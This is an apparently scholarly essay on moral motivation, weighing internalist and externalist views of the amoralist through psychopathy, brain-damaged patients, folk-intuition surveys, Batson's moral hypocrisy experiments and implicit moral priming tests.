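In *Introduction to the Emotional Grammar of Psychopaths*, Tovar-Bohórquez (2026) applies a version of Hare's idea to real people. He argues that many of the acceptable verdicts psychopathic people give are "second-order" judgments, which they formulate strategically from their knowledge of local norms. He says we should determine what such people really judge primarily from how they typically behave in similar situations, not from what they say. This is sensible advice about practiced liars, but it would misclassify many other people. It would imply that a man who has cheated on his wife for years and despises himself for it judges that cheating is fine. Tovar-Bohórquez could appeal to the man's guilt, since he also ties real moral judgments to feelings, but then behavior would no longer be the main evidence.

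### The blind woman who can name colors

Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), gave internalists a reason to doubt the amoralist that doesn't depend on whom she is quoting. He imagines a person blind from birth who can apply color words reliably, perhaps by wearing a device that presses a different pattern on her skin for each color. She correctly calls tomatoes red and grass green, and she can say that orange lies between red and yellow. Some philosophers would say that she has mastered the word "red," and others that full mastery requires the ability to have the visual experience. Her accuracy can't settle this, because both sides agree that she is accurate. Smith thinks the amoralist's accuracy with "wrong" likewise can't settle whether she has mastered that word. In his view, she tries to make moral judgments but fails.

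The blind woman may lack part of the concept of red, or only the usual way of applying it. A blind man lacks only the usual way of applying the concept of a triangle. He can learn by touch which blocks are triangular, and nobody would say that he lacks the concept itself. If sighted people wrongly tell him that a block has four sides, he can count again and correct them.

The woman with the device can't correct sighted people in this way. If the device signals green for a tomato that everyone with normal sight sees as red in good daylight, she should conclude that it is broken. Her use of "red" depends on an experience that other people have and she doesn't, so she plausibly lacks part of what they grasp.

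The analogy therefore supports internalists if wrongness is like redness, and externalists if it is like being triangular. The amoralist who condemns meat-eating in a society of contented meat-eaters resembles the man with the block, because she rechecks her argument when others disagree rather than treating their reactions as decisive. An internalist can reply that wrongness depends less directly on what moves people, but externalists reject that theory of wrongness. Smith's example shows that someone can use a word reliably without fully possessing the concept, but it doesn't show that motivation is what the amoralist needs to fully possess the concept of wrongness.

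Denham (2011), in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, argues that moral properties are like redness. She defends a view she finds in Iris Murdoch, that understanding what morality requires involves compassionate attention to other people, and that this attention itself draws a person to act. Denham compares moral judgment to seeing what a picture shows. Most people looking at a still life directly see a bowl of fruit, but someone with a certain kind of brain damage might see only lines and patches of color. In principle, he could learn to work out what a picture shows from an enormous rule book that lists the outlines of familiar objects as grid coordinates.

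The rule-book reader would be slow, and he would be unable to interpret an unusual painting. But if he worked out that a canvas showed a bowl of fruit, he would surely believe that it did. Denham herself describes him as making pictorial judgments, though by inference rather than perception. If the amoralist is like him, she reaches her moral beliefs by a laborious and less reliable route. That would be a deficiency, and she might make mistakes in cases that no rule covers, but she would still be making moral judgments.

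### Four versions of internalism

Even if some amoralists are possible, they may refute only some kinds of internalism. Its defenders have proposed several versions, each of which is a conditional:

- **Unconditional:** Necessarily, if a person judges that she morally ought to do something, she has at least some motivation to do it.
- **For rational agents (Smith):** Necessarily, if a person judges that she morally ought to do something, then either she has at least some motivation to do it or she is practically irrational.
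- **For normal agents (James Dreier, 1990):** Necessarily, if a person judges that she morally ought to do something, and her condition is normal, she has at least some motivation to do it.
- **For communities (Jon Tresan, 2006 and 2009):** Necessarily, if a person judges that she morally ought to do something, she belongs to a community in which moral judgments generally come with motivation.

None of these claims requires the motivation to outweigh competing ones. A woman who judges that she ought to visit her father but goes to the beach instead satisfies all of them if, on the way there, she felt some motivation to visit him.

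The restrictions to rational and normal agents allow for people whose motivation has broken down. Someone in a deep depression may judge that she ought to answer her friend's letters and feel no motivation to do it. But the restrictions must be defined independently of moral motivation. If "rational" only meant "moved by one's moral judgments," Smith's version would be trivially true. He avoids this by holding that to judge an act right is, roughly, to believe that one would want oneself to do it if one were fully rational. Someone who believes this and has no desire to do the act is therefore incoherent by her own standards.

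On Tresan's communal version, an amoralist's judgment could count as moral because it belongs to a practice that moves most people. Similarly, a banknote is money only because people generally accept it, but a hermit who has no use for money can still have one in his drawer. Kauppinen (2013), in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, says that internalists appeal to the practicality of morality, without which judging would seem to lack a point. This supports the communal version better than the unconditional one, because the practice can still have a point when one person's judgments don't move him.

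| Version | Does the amoralist refute it? | What does a complete lack of motivation show? |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Yes, if she is possible at all | She has not made the judgment |
| Rational agents | Only if she is practically rational | She has not made the judgment, or she is irrational |
| Normal agents | Only if her condition is normal | She has not made the judgment, or something is abnormal |
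| Communities | No, although a whole community of amoralists would | Nothing about her in particular |

All four versions are claims about people who have made a moral judgment, but an observer must first infer from a speaker's words that she has made one. If he accepts unconditional internalism and is 80 percent sure that she has judged that she ought to give to charity, he can be at least 80 percent sure that she has some motivation to give. But the theory doesn't make her words better evidence that she has made the judgment.

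Inferring a lack of judgment from a lack of motivation is also difficult. Suppose that 100 people tell a charity worker, apparently sincerely, that they ought to give. Ninety of them judge that they ought to, but 9 of those 90 are too depressed or apathetic to feel any motivation. The other 10 neither make the judgment nor feel motivated. So 19 people feel no motivation, and 9 of them, or about 47 percent, have made the judgment. If the worker learns that someone feels no motivation, his confidence that she has made the judgment should therefore fall from 90 percent to 47 percent. If he can also rule out depression and anything else that makes a person irrational or abnormal, it should fall to zero on the rational and normal versions of internalism. An externalist would say that even a healthy speaker who feels no motivation may judge that she ought to give and not care.

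These versions also apply only to judgments about what a person herself ought to do. Faraci and McPherson, in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, explicitly set aside how judgments of other people's behavior affect motivation. The shopper's remark that the customer was wrong to keep the money is about someone else's behavior. To apply even unconditional internalism, a listener would first have to find out what she thinks she ought to do if a cashier makes the same mistake with her.

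### When people change their minds

Smith has another argument for internalism. Motivation reliably follows judgment in good and strong-willed people. Suppose a woman thinks she ought to vote for one party and intends to, but a friend convinces her on the eve of the election that she ought to vote for the other. If she is good and strong-willed, she will now want to vote for the other party. Smith thinks her new judgment explains this change, since a rational person wants to do what she judges right.

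Externalists have a simple alternative explanation, which is that the voter wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. When she changes her mind about which vote is right, this standing desire gives her a new motive. Desires of this sort are common outside morality. A man who wants to see the best film in town will want to see a different one if a review convinces him that it is better, but we don't conclude from this that beliefs about films motivate people by themselves.

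Smith objects that this makes good people seem unattractive. A good person, he says, cares directly about her children, her friends and justice, but on the externalist account she cares about them only because it is right to, as if morality were a fetish. He borrows an example from Bernard Williams in which a man can save either his wife or a stranger. If the man is motivated by the thought that she is his wife *and* that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, Williams says he has had "one thought too many".

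The objection works if a good person's *only* motive is to do right, but externalists needn't describe good people that way. The voter can care directly about poor families and also want to do right, and the desire to do right can motivate her when she is unsure what would help them. Svavarsdóttir adds that this desire can also produce new direct concerns. Someone may start visiting a lonely neighbor because she thinks she ought to, and after a few months go because she likes him. In *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation*, Strandberg starts from Smith's argument, asks what moral motivation is about, and explains how externalists can draw on several accounts to answer.

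The alternative therefore seems good enough to block Smith's argument for internalism. Even if the argument succeeded, it wouldn't help much with the amoralist, because Smith describes the pattern only for good and strong-willed people, and the amoralist isn't good. Externalists expect the pattern not to hold for people who don't care about doing right. Smith would say that such people are irrational or haven't really changed their judgment.

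### What nonphilosophers say

Since philosophers report conflicting reactions to amoralists, some researchers have asked people who have no theory to defend. Shaun Nichols, the first to do this, told 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal of normal intelligence who has no emotional reaction to hurting people and has killed for money. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Nichols asked whether John *really understands* that it is morally wrong, and 85 percent of the students said yes. He took this as evidence against Smith's version of internalism.

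Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014), in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, repeated the study word for word with 93 people from an online labor marketplace, and only 48 percent said yes. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the two groups probably differed in some way. Björnsson and colleagues also list faults in the story. It doesn't say that John has no motivation at all to avoid hurting people, or that he is practically rational, which he must be to serve as a counterexample to Smith's view. Readers may credit a murderer with understanding because they want to hold him responsible. And someone can understand that an act is wrong, in the sense of knowing that it is classified as wrong, without believing it himself.

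Strandberg and Björklund, in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, used a less lurid example. They asked 176 people in Sweden, almost all of them students, about Anna, who watches a television program about a famine and is "not motivated at all, not to any extent" to give money. Could it be that she thinks she is morally required to give some? Each participant answered several versions of the question:

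| What participants read about Anna | Said that she could think so |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 76% |
| She is mentally healthy and functions normally | 79% |
| She is deeply depressed | 79% |
| She is apathetic | 60% |
| She is a psychopath | 42% |

Conditional internalism predicts that people will say yes about the depressed Anna, whose condition explains her lack of motivation, and no about the healthy one. They said yes equally often about both. Another scenario described a society in which nobody is ever motivated to give to the starving, and 72 percent thought its citizens could still judge that they ought to give. Tresan's version of internalism allows this, as long as the citizens' other moral judgments motivate them. But when Strandberg and Björklund later described a society in which *no* moral classification ever motivates anyone, 81 percent still said yes.

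The psychopath is the exception, mainly because of participants who had never studied philosophy. Of these, 31 said that a psychopath could judge that she ought to give, and 58 said that she couldn't. Most of the same people allowed that a healthy but unmotivated Anna could make this judgment, so a lack of motivation can't explain their answers about the psychopath. Strandberg and Björklund suspect that they thought a person without empathy can't make moral judgments at all.

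Björnsson and colleagues' own experiments suggest the opposite. They describe a character, Anna, who classifies acts as "morally right" and "morally wrong" just as other people do, but is never influenced by these classifications. She is choosing between two identical phones at the same price, and if she takes the one on the left, twenty dollars will go to starving children. She thinks that not taking it would be a typical example of what she classifies as wrong, but tells the cashier that she doesn't care which phone she gets. Since the good deed costs her nothing, self-interest can't be overriding a weaker moral motive.

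The researchers varied why she is unmoved. They also varied the question, asking different people whether she *understands*, *believes* or *herself thinks* that it is wrong not to choose the charitable phone. In a scenario designed to check that people were paying attention, Anna prefers the color of the other phone, struggles with herself, buys it and feels guilty. The percentages below are of those who said yes, in groups of 33 to 88 people:

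| Scenario | Understands | Believes | Herself thinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| She struggles and gives in to temptation | 85% | 80% | not asked |
| A personal crisis has left her listless | 81% | 70% | not asked |
| She is a psychopath | 76% | 46% | 49% |
| No explanation | 55% | 36% | not asked |
| She only reports how others use "wrong" | 51% | 45% | 20% |

People were much more willing to say that the psychopath understands than that she believes. This doesn't seem to be because they wanted to blame her. When Björnsson and colleagues changed the story so that she shoots a hiker to test a rifle sight, the share of people who said that she understood fell to 58 percent.

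The answers about belief depend heavily on why Anna is unmoved. Björnsson and colleagues suggest that people assume by default that a moral judgment comes with motivation, and make an exception if something has evidently blocked the motivation. This fits conditional internalism quite well. They tentatively conclude that most people have an internalist understanding of moral belief.

They also discount many of the answers that seem to favor externalism. People attributed belief to the psychopath and to the woman who merely reports others' usage at almost the same rate, 46 and 45 percent. On every theory, a person can report others' usage without making a moral judgment, so some of those who said the psychopath "believes" may not have been attributing a moral judgment to her either. But the answers to the third question count against treating the two women alike. Only 20 percent said that the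 woman who reports others' usage *herself* thinks it is wrong, compared with 49 percent for the psychopath. Many people evidently saw the psychopath as having a view of her own, which is what an externalist would say and what Hare's redescription can't explain.

The two surveys may conflict less than they appear to. Strandberg and Björklund asked whether an unmotivated person *could* think she is morally required to act, whereas Björnsson and colleagues asked whether she *does*. Someone who takes a lack of motivation as strong evidence against a moral judgment, but not as proof, would answer yes to the first question and often no to the second. This explanation suits externalists, but it isn't certain, because Björnsson and colleagues stressed that Anna classifies acts as others do, to keep readers from inferring from her indifference that she hadn't thought about the matter.

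Even a clear majority would only show what people mean by "moral judgment." Experts are about as divided as everyone else. In a survey of 102 philosophers who specialize in such questions, 45 accepted or leaned toward internalism and 37 accepted or leaned toward externalism.

### Patients who stopped caring

In 1975, surgeons removed a brain tumor and parts of both frontal lobes from a 35-year-old man known in the literature as EVR. He had been a successful professional, happily married with two children. After the operation, his intelligence and memory scores were still high, but he went bankrupt through reckless business ventures, divorced twice, and could no longer hold a job.

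He is one of the patients with ventromedial damage whom Roskies and Cholbi argued about. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, Roskies (2003) argues that the internalists' thesis is either too weak to be interesting or substantive but false, because these patients are "walking counterexamples" to it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation* lists the main evidence. The patients do well on Kohlberg's test of moral reasoning, which suggests that they still make moral judgments. Yet they show weak skin-conductance responses, the slight changes in sweating that normally accompany emotional arousal, and some of them say they no longer feel what they think they should.

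Roskies proposes an explanation in which a person needs the ventromedial cortex to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. On her model, damage in adulthood cuts the connection between moral thought and the systems that produce emotion and action. She compares this to hippocampal damage, which prevents patients from forming new memories but leaves many old ones intact. We don't doubt that such a patient believes what he tells us about his childhood. The model also explains why people who suffer ventromedial damage early in life fail to learn moral concepts.

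If Roskies is right, these patients are more like people who lost their sight at 35, who surely still know what "red" means, than like Smith's woman, who was blind from birth. A psychopathic person who never cared about anyone has more in common with her. The survey participants seem to have made a similar distinction, since 70 percent attributed belief to the listless Anna, who used to care, and only 46 percent to the psychopath.

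Cholbi suggests that the patients reason from moral claims they merely suppose, as a debater does. Roskies replies that hypothetical reasoning alone can't produce a verdict. The patients give verdicts that match other people's, so Roskies concludes that they must start from some moral claim they don't merely suppose. Cholbi could reply that they merely suppose that claim too, but Roskies thinks he would then have to explain why an operation on the frontal lobes would turn a lifetime of moral beliefs into suppositions with exactly the same content.

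Cholbi also argues that the patients can't reliably report their moral beliefs, because they have trouble attributing beliefs to other people. Roskies answers that knowing one's own mind may require a general grasp of what beliefs are, but not skill at guessing what others believe. For example, the mathematician Pierre de Fermat could tell that he believed his famous last theorem, although he would have had no justification for attributing that belief to anyone else.

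These replies make it plausible that the patients have moral beliefs. The evidence that they have *no* moral motivation is less convincing. Unconditional internalism requires only some motivation, and a weak skin response to a disturbing picture doesn't show that a patient has no motivation to keep a promise. *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* (2017) offers another interpretation, on which the patients' judgments about what they ought to do are weaker than other people's, and their motivation is correspondingly weaker. If "weaker" means less confident, researchers could test this by asking the patients how sure they are or seeing how easily they change their minds under pressure.

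The patients' verdicts are not entirely normal either. Six people with ventromedial damage on both sides of the brain were unusually willing to endorse sacrificing one person to save several when the act was emotionally repellent, though they judged other kinds of moral cases normally. Some of their verdicts may therefore have depended on the emotions they lost. But this affects only some judgments, and Roskies needs only one that the patients make without being motivated to act on it.

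The patients are not counterexamples to Smith's version of internalism in any case, because it allows exceptions for people who are practically irrational. EVR neglected his own interests as badly as anyone else's, so it is easy to call him practically irrational. Roskies would probably reply that this exception puts Smith on the side of her dilemma where internalism is too weak to be a substantive claim. Whether it does depends on how Smith can explain irrationality. If EVR is irrational because he keeps ruining himself, the claim has substance, since we can check whether he is irrational without looking at his moral life. But that kind of irrationality wouldn't explain an amoralist who looks after her own interests well.

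### Why the debate doesn't end

Externalists and internalists can agree about how a psychopathic person talks, reasons and behaves. Externalists say he makes moral judgments because he applies "wrong" correctly and draws the right inferences, and they conclude that moral judgment doesn't require motivation. Internalists deny that his judgments are genuinely moral because they don't motivate him, and they conclude that he is not a counterexample to internalism. Victor Kumar points out that each side seems to have assumed its own criterion for moral judgment, and only the internalist's includes motivation, so neither side could have reached a different conclusion.

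The same thing happens with the patients. Roskies accuses Cholbi of arguing in a circle by assuming internalism when he doubts their moral beliefs because of their behavior. An internalist could object that she assumes externalism when she doesn't count their indifference as a reason to distrust their words.

Avoiding this circularity would require a way to identify moral judgments without first assuming whether they must motivate. Kumar looks for one by treating moral judgment as a natural kind, like gold, whose nature people discover by studying samples rather than consulting definitions.

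## Dispositions and automatic reactions behind the words

If moral judgments are beliefs, as cognitivists think, a speaker judges that an act was wrong if she believes it was. Philosophers of mind disagree about what it takes to believe something, but their theories cover beliefs of every kind, from where a car is parked to whether God exists. We can therefore use these theories to assess whether a sincere speaker believes what she says, without first deciding whether moral judgments must motivate the people who make them.

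### Whether sincere assent is enough

Some philosophers think that considered assent settles what a person believes. Saul Kripke proposed that if a normal English speaker reflects on a sentence and sincerely assents to it, she believes what it says. L. Jonathan Cohen described belief as a disposition to feel that something is true when one considers it, whether or not one is willing to act on it. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2017) calls such views intellectualist and argues against them using the example of an imagined graduate student, Daniel.

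Daniel says that low-wage workers deserve at least as much respect as lawyers and professors. He has no doubts about this view, defends it against his right-leaning uncle, votes accordingly and tips well. In person, though, he is deferential to doctors and managers and condescending to the people who clear his table. He steps aside in the hallway for well-dressed people. If he saw a man who looked like a migrant laborer stretched out in an exit-row seat and a man who looked like an engineer squeezed into a middle seat, he would briefly feel that something was wrong. Daniel suspects all this about himself and tries to do better, but his efforts usually seem forced.

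An intellectualist says that Daniel believes in equal respect and also has some bad habits. Tamar Gendler calls such automatic responses "aliefs" and argues that they differ from beliefs because they don't change in response to evidence. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, replies that this contrast is exaggerated. Automatic responses can adjust to new facts, as when he starts parking in a new lot and begins walking in the new direction without thinking. And many people would keep their considered political opinions long after the evidence turned against them.

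In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel sets out his own view that a belief is a pattern of dispositions to act, think and feel in certain ways. In an example he takes from Gilbert Ryle, someone who believes that the ice is thin will say so and draw conclusions from it, but she will also skate carefully, picture accidents and warn other people. Daniel has the dispositions that show up in argument but lacks many of the others, so Schwitzgebel concludes that Daniel is in between believing and not believing that the workers deserve equal respect. Whether we say that Daniel believes it can depend on who is asking. If the uncle wants to know which side Daniel will take at dinner, we can tell him that Daniel believes in equal respect, but the same answer would mislead a waiter who wants to know what sort of customer Daniel will be.

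Being in between is different from being unsure. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's *Two Roles for Belief Attribution* (2017) thought it strange that someone could defend a view so vehemently on the basis of a single "half-baked" state. But Daniel is fully confident, not 50 percent confident, whenever he considers the question. That confidence doesn't show in the rest of his conduct.

Philosophers have offered at least three other descriptions of such people:

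- **Daniel believes the opposite of what he says.** David Hunter thinks people can have beliefs that they themselves reject as false. This captures how Daniel treats waiters, but leaves out everything he would say and conclude when he thought about the matter.
- **His belief shifts.** Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, defends the view that a person's confidence can change sharply with the context. Schwitzgebel objects that Daniel can show both sides at once, for instance by lecturing a housekeeper about class prejudice in a way that talks down to her.
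- **He believes both.** Brie Gertler seems to favor this. Schwitzgebel finds it confusing unless we add in which respects Daniel acts like a believer in equality, and once we have added that, he thinks the claim that he believes both tells us nothing more.

In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne agrees that intellectualism is mistaken, but thinks people like Daniel show that belief can be constitutively tied to speech or to action, not both. Schwitzgebel ties it to both, so he has to allow for in-between cases.

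Schwitzgebel thinks the word "belief" leaves cases like Daniel's open, and he doesn't claim that the facts about Daniel refute intellectualism. He recommends the more demanding use of the word because the intellectualist use makes it too easy for people to feel good about themselves. An intellectualist could accept every fact about Daniel's behavior and call that behavior a failure to live up to his beliefs.

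The choice matters less for moral judgment than one might expect, because Schwitzgebel separates believing something from judging it. He uses "judgment" for an event in which a person sincerely concludes that something is so. Each time Daniel thinks about the question, he judges that the workers deserve equal respect. Even on Schwitzgebel's view, then, sincere assent establishes a moral judgment if the judgment is such an event, but only part of it if the judgment is a lasting belief. When we say that the shopper thinks the customer was wrong to keep the money, we usually expect her to still think so tomorrow, and perhaps to hand back extra change herself.

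The dispositional view gives us a reason to doubt Daniel's belief, but an internalist can't use the same reason against the amoralist, even though she doesn't act as if keeping the money were wrong. Dispositions depend on what a person wants. A skater who would enjoy seeing the others fall in won't warn them that the ice is thin, and Schwitzgebel says this doesn't count at all against the skater's belief that it is. The amoralist has a similar excuse for her inaction, because she doesn't care about doing right. Daniel doesn't have this excuse, because he wants to treat people with respect, and what goes wrong includes his unreflective sense of who belongs in which seat.

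### Weakness of will and hypocrisy

Three car salespeople say it is wrong to hide a car's accident record from a buyer, but all three have hidden one. Helen thinks it is wrong but gives in when she is behind on her rent, then feels guilty and resolves to stop. Victor also thinks it is wrong, but he cares more about seeming honest than about being honest. He tells customers how much he despises crooked dealers, which helps him sell the car. Nadia learned the rule from a training video and has never formed her own view. She would stop repeating the rule if the company withdrew the video.

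Helen is weak-willed, Victor is a hypocrite, and Nadia doesn't judge that the lie is wrong. Someone who saw only the sales records couldn't tell them apart. Catching a person in hypocrisy doesn't settle what he thinks either, because a hypocrite may believe the lie is wrong or may only pretend to.

There is also no sharp line between Helen and Daniel. Schwitzgebel suggests looking at how widely a person fails to live up to what she says and whether her other judgments fail in the same way. If Helen hides records only when she needs the money, we can call it weakness of will. If she also thinks honest colleagues are naive and is surprised when cheated buyers get angry, she is closer to an in-between case.

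C. Daniel Batson's experiments show how far people's choices can depart from what they call moral. *In a very different voice* (Batson, Kobrynowicz and colleagues, 1997) reports three small studies with 80 female undergraduates. Each student had to assign one task to herself and another to a second participant, who didn't in fact exist. One task offered a reward, and the other was dull.

In the first study, the experimenters didn't mention morality. Sixteen of the 20 women took the better task, and only one said afterward that this was the moral choice. In the second, the experimenters suggested flipping a coin. Ten of the 20 did, and nine of them got the better task. So did nine of the ten who didn't flip. A fair coin produces at least nine wins in ten flips only about 1 percent of the time (11/1,024), so some of the women almost certainly ignored the result or fudged it. In the third study,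 participants were more likely to accept the experimenter's assignment when it gave them the better task.

Batson and his coauthors concluded that people want to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifices of being moral, a motive they call moral hypocrisy. Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, then asked how people manage to appear moral to themselves. They might misperceive what they did as moral, or they might avoid comparing it with their standards. The studies supported the second explanation but not the first. A person who has to avoid comparing her conduct with a standard presumably has the standard, so this is some evidence that the moral judgment was present but did not guide what she did.

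Participants who flipped a coin and took the better task rated their choice as more moral than did those who took it without flipping. In *Moral hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002) found no support for the idea that participants who had won the flip honestly raised the first group's average rating.

*Hypocrites Or Maligned Cooperative Participants?* argues that Batson's setup brings moral norms into conflict, and that researchers can mistake the result for selfishness. One of the two participants has to get the dull task, and a participant may think she is entitled to look after herself. If she thought that giving away the better task would be generous but not required, she could take it without doing anything she judged to be wrong, and still deny that taking it was "the moral choice." This is a reasonable doubt about the first study, but it doesn't explain why people would flip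 a coin and then ignore how it landed.

People can make the same choice and say different things about it. Live Science's *Why We're All Moral Hypocrites* describes a later experiment in which 85 percent of 42 people gave themselves the easier of two tasks, although they could have let a computer assign the tasks at random. They thought their decision was fair. Batson's first group behaved almost identically, but nearly all of them declined to call their choice moral. An observer who inferred people's opinions from their choices would have been wrong about one of the groups. The women in Batson's study had little to gain by admitting that their choice wasn't moral, which makes their admission more credible than the offender's speech to the parole board.

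A single failure to act on a stated moral judgment is weak evidence that the speaker doesn't hold it. *Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence Beliefs and Belief to Behavior Inferences* (2025) argues that people often assume beliefs are the main cause of behavior, but that even psychologists' theories haven't explained when a particular belief influences what someone does. A long record of failures is better evidence, but a determined hypocrite who does hold the judgment can have the same record.

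### Reactions too fast to control

Psychologists have looked for moral attitudes in responses that people don't have time to plan. In sequential priming, a word or picture (the prime) flashes on a screen just before the item a participant has to classify (the target). If the prime affects her answer even though she is trying to ignore it, researchers infer that she reacted to it automatically.

*Implicit moral evaluations* (Cameron, Payne and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of automatic moral reactions. A yellow word appears for a tenth of a second, followed by a blank screen and then a blue word. The participant tries to ignore the yellow word and presses one key if the blue word names something morally wrong and another if it doesn't, usually within about half a second. For example, she might see "murder" and then "baking." If she mistakenly calls baking wrong more often after "murder"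 than after "golf," the first word has influenced her answers.

Mistakes alone don't reveal an automatic moral reaction, because she may also be slow, careless or inclined to call everything wrong. Cameron and colleagues therefore used a form of process dissociation, a method that estimates several influences from one set of answers. Their model has three probabilities:

- I (intentional judgment): she manages to classify the second word correctly.
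- U (unintentional judgment): if she doesn't, her reaction to the first word decides her answer.
- B (bias): if neither happens, she presses "wrong" anyway.

The probability that she answers "wrong" is then

P(wrong | "murder," then "theft") = I + (1 − I) × [U + (1 − U) × B]

P(wrong | "murder," then "baking") = (1 − I) × [U + (1 − U) × B].

Her control and her automatic reaction favor the same answer in the first case and opposite answers in the second. The two expressions differ only by I, so subtracting the percentage of "wrong" answers in the second case from the percentage in the first gives an estimate of how much control she had. In an experiment, 100 students answered "wrong" 78 percent of the time in the first case and 41 percent in the second, a difference of 37 points. The full model, which also uses other word pairs, gave estimates of 0.38 for I and 0.55 for B.

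To find out whether the reaction is specifically moral, the experimenters added unpleasant words that don't name wrongs, such as "cancer." U was 0.21 after moral wrongs and 0.12 after these other words, and the model sets it to zero after neutral words. Putting the estimates into the second formula reproduces the students' mistakes well:

| First word | Neutral second word called "wrong" | Model's prediction |
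|---|---|---|
| A moral wrong, such as "murder" | 41% | 40% |
| Unpleasant but not a wrong, such as "cancer" | 37% | 37% |
| Neutral, such as "golf" | 33% | 34% |

An earlier experiment supports treating I and U as separate processes. When the experimenters cut the time limit from 800 to 400 milliseconds, I fell from 0.76 to 0.32, but U hardly changed (0.38 and 0.35).

Across four experiments, 235 students also filled in personality questionnaires. Those who reported more psychopathic traits had a weaker automatic reaction to moral wrongs (a correlation of −0.20). Those more prone to guilt, measured by questions such as how uncomfortable they would feel about keeping extra change a store gave them by mistake, had a somewhat stronger reaction (0.17). The corresponding correlations for words like "cancer" were weaker and not statistically reliable.

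### Stating a rule and appreciating it

These participants were students, few of whom would have scored high on the clinical checklist. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a coauthor of the priming study, describes similar tests in prisoners. Prisoners low in psychopathy reacted automatically to words for moral wrongs, while those high in psychopathy reacted much more weakly or not at all. The latter group still reacted normally to unpleasant words that had nothing to do with morality. The essay gives no sample sizes or statistics, so readers can't tell how large or certain the difference is.

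He draws on a legal distinction. In many places, a defendant can plead insanity if a mental disorder left her unable to *appreciate* that her conduct was wrong, and the law treats this as more than knowing that people forbid it. But statutes and court decisions don't explain clearly what appreciation is. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To appreciate that an act is wrong, a person needs an implicit moral attitude toward such acts.
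2. People high in psychopathy lack this attitude even toward murder and assault.
3. So they don't appreciate that murder and assault are wrong, although they can state the rules against them.

He concludes that psychopathic people don't make moral judgments in the sense that other people do, and that when they call murder wrong, they use the word in inverted commas, to manipulate people or fit in. He thinks courts should find them not guilty by reason of insanity and confine them in secure institutions that aim at treatment rather than retribution.

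The argument has an advantage over one based on verdicts, because psychopathic people can learn which verdicts to give. *Neural correlates of moral and non-moral emotion in female psychopathy*, for example, found no correlation between incarcerated women's psychopathy scores and how severely they rated pictured transgressions. A reaction that takes less than a second is much harder to fake. The prisoners in the priming study also reacted normally to unpleasant words, so they probably did not just ignore the primes better than other people do.

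Yoder, Harenski and colleagues (2015) offer less direct support in *Neural networks underlying implicit and explicit moral evaluations in psychopathy*. They scanned 88 incarcerated men while the men watched people harm or help each other. In a task that tested moral evaluation only implicitly, high psychopathy was associated with less activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the caudate when the men watched harm as opposed to help. This suggests that men high in psychopathy process harm differently. But the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex supports deliberate reasoning, so lower activity there doesn't clearly indicate a missing automatic reaction.

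### Whether the reaction is moral

Cameron and colleagues tested whether people react to words like "murder" only because the words are unpleasant. They chose moral and nonmoral words that earlier raters had found about equally unpleasant and arousing, and the moral words still had the stronger effect. The difference was reliable in two experiments and just short of reliable in a third. *Implicit evaluations of moral agents reflect intent and outcome* supports the same conclusion with another fast test. In two studies with 826 people, automatic evaluations of a person depended on what she meant to do as well as on what happened. A simple dislike of bad outcomes wouldn't depend on her intentions.

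However, the students often confused the unpleasant with the immoral. When they had to classify a word like "cancer" or "accident", they called it morally wrong more than half the time. The model fit the data only after Cameron and colleagues left out those trials. The study of incarcerated women found a milder version of this confusion. The women and a comparison group outside prison rated how severe a transgression each picture showed. Their ratings averaged 2.4 for unpleasant pictures without a moral violation, compared with 1.5 for neutral pictures and 4.0 for moral ones.

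The test has another problem, which better word lists wouldn't fix. Participants spend the whole session sorting words into "wrong" and "not wrong," so when "murder" appears as a prime, they may start pressing the key for "wrong" because that is how they would sort it. The test would then measure how automatically a person classifies murder as wrong, and someone who uses "wrong" only in inverted commas could do that with enough practice.

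Cameron and colleagues recognized that participants might be reacting to what society condemns, so they asked some students to name wrongs they personally opposed. These had about the same effect as the standard words, but the most common answers were murder and rape, which society also condemns. Voters leaving the polls after a North Carolina referendum on banning gay marriage offered a better test, because they disagreed with one another. Words for gay marriage seemed to have an effect like that of words for moral wrongs only on voters who supported the ban. But the 63 voters made so few mistakes that the estimates are very imprecise, and the difference between supporters and opponents was not quite reliable.

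### What a score says about one person

A court would have to decide whether a particular defendant has the reaction, and the priming test is too noisy for that, at least in the version the students took. Each student saw 40 trials of each type, and the average student called neutral words wrong 8 percentage points more often after a moral wrong than after a neutral word. With so few trials, one student's difference has a standard error of about 11 points from chance alone. A student whose true reaction was exactly average would show no effect, or a reversed one, about 23 percent of the time.

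Suppose a defendant shows no effect. Someone with no automatic reaction would get this result about 50 percent of the time, and someone with the reaction about 23 percent of the time, so the result is about 2.2 times as likely if he lacks the reaction. A court that began at even odds should become about 68 percent confident that he lacks it. But Sinnott-Armstrong needs a specifically moral reaction, and testing for that means comparing "murder" with "cancer." The average difference between those is only 4 points, so by the same rough calculation the court's confidence would rise only to about 58 percent. The full model also uses the trials on which the second word names a wrong, which helps a little. But it did not give stable estimates for 10 of the 245 students with complete data, and it fit poorly for another 21.

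The correlation of −0.20 is also too weak to identify individuals. It is only slightly stronger than the .14 correlation between psychopathy and atypical verdicts. The link may be stronger among prisoners, whose psychopathy scores can be much higher. Correlations like these can support a claim about psychopathic people in general, but not about a particular person.

### Part of the judgment or a companion

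Even with a perfect test, Sinnott-Armstrong would still have to defend the first step of his argument by giving a reason to think that the automatic reaction is part of appreciating that an act is wrong. Most people who judge murder wrong probably react badly to the thought of it, but the reaction could be evidence of their judgment without being part of it, as a wedding ring is evidence of a marriage.

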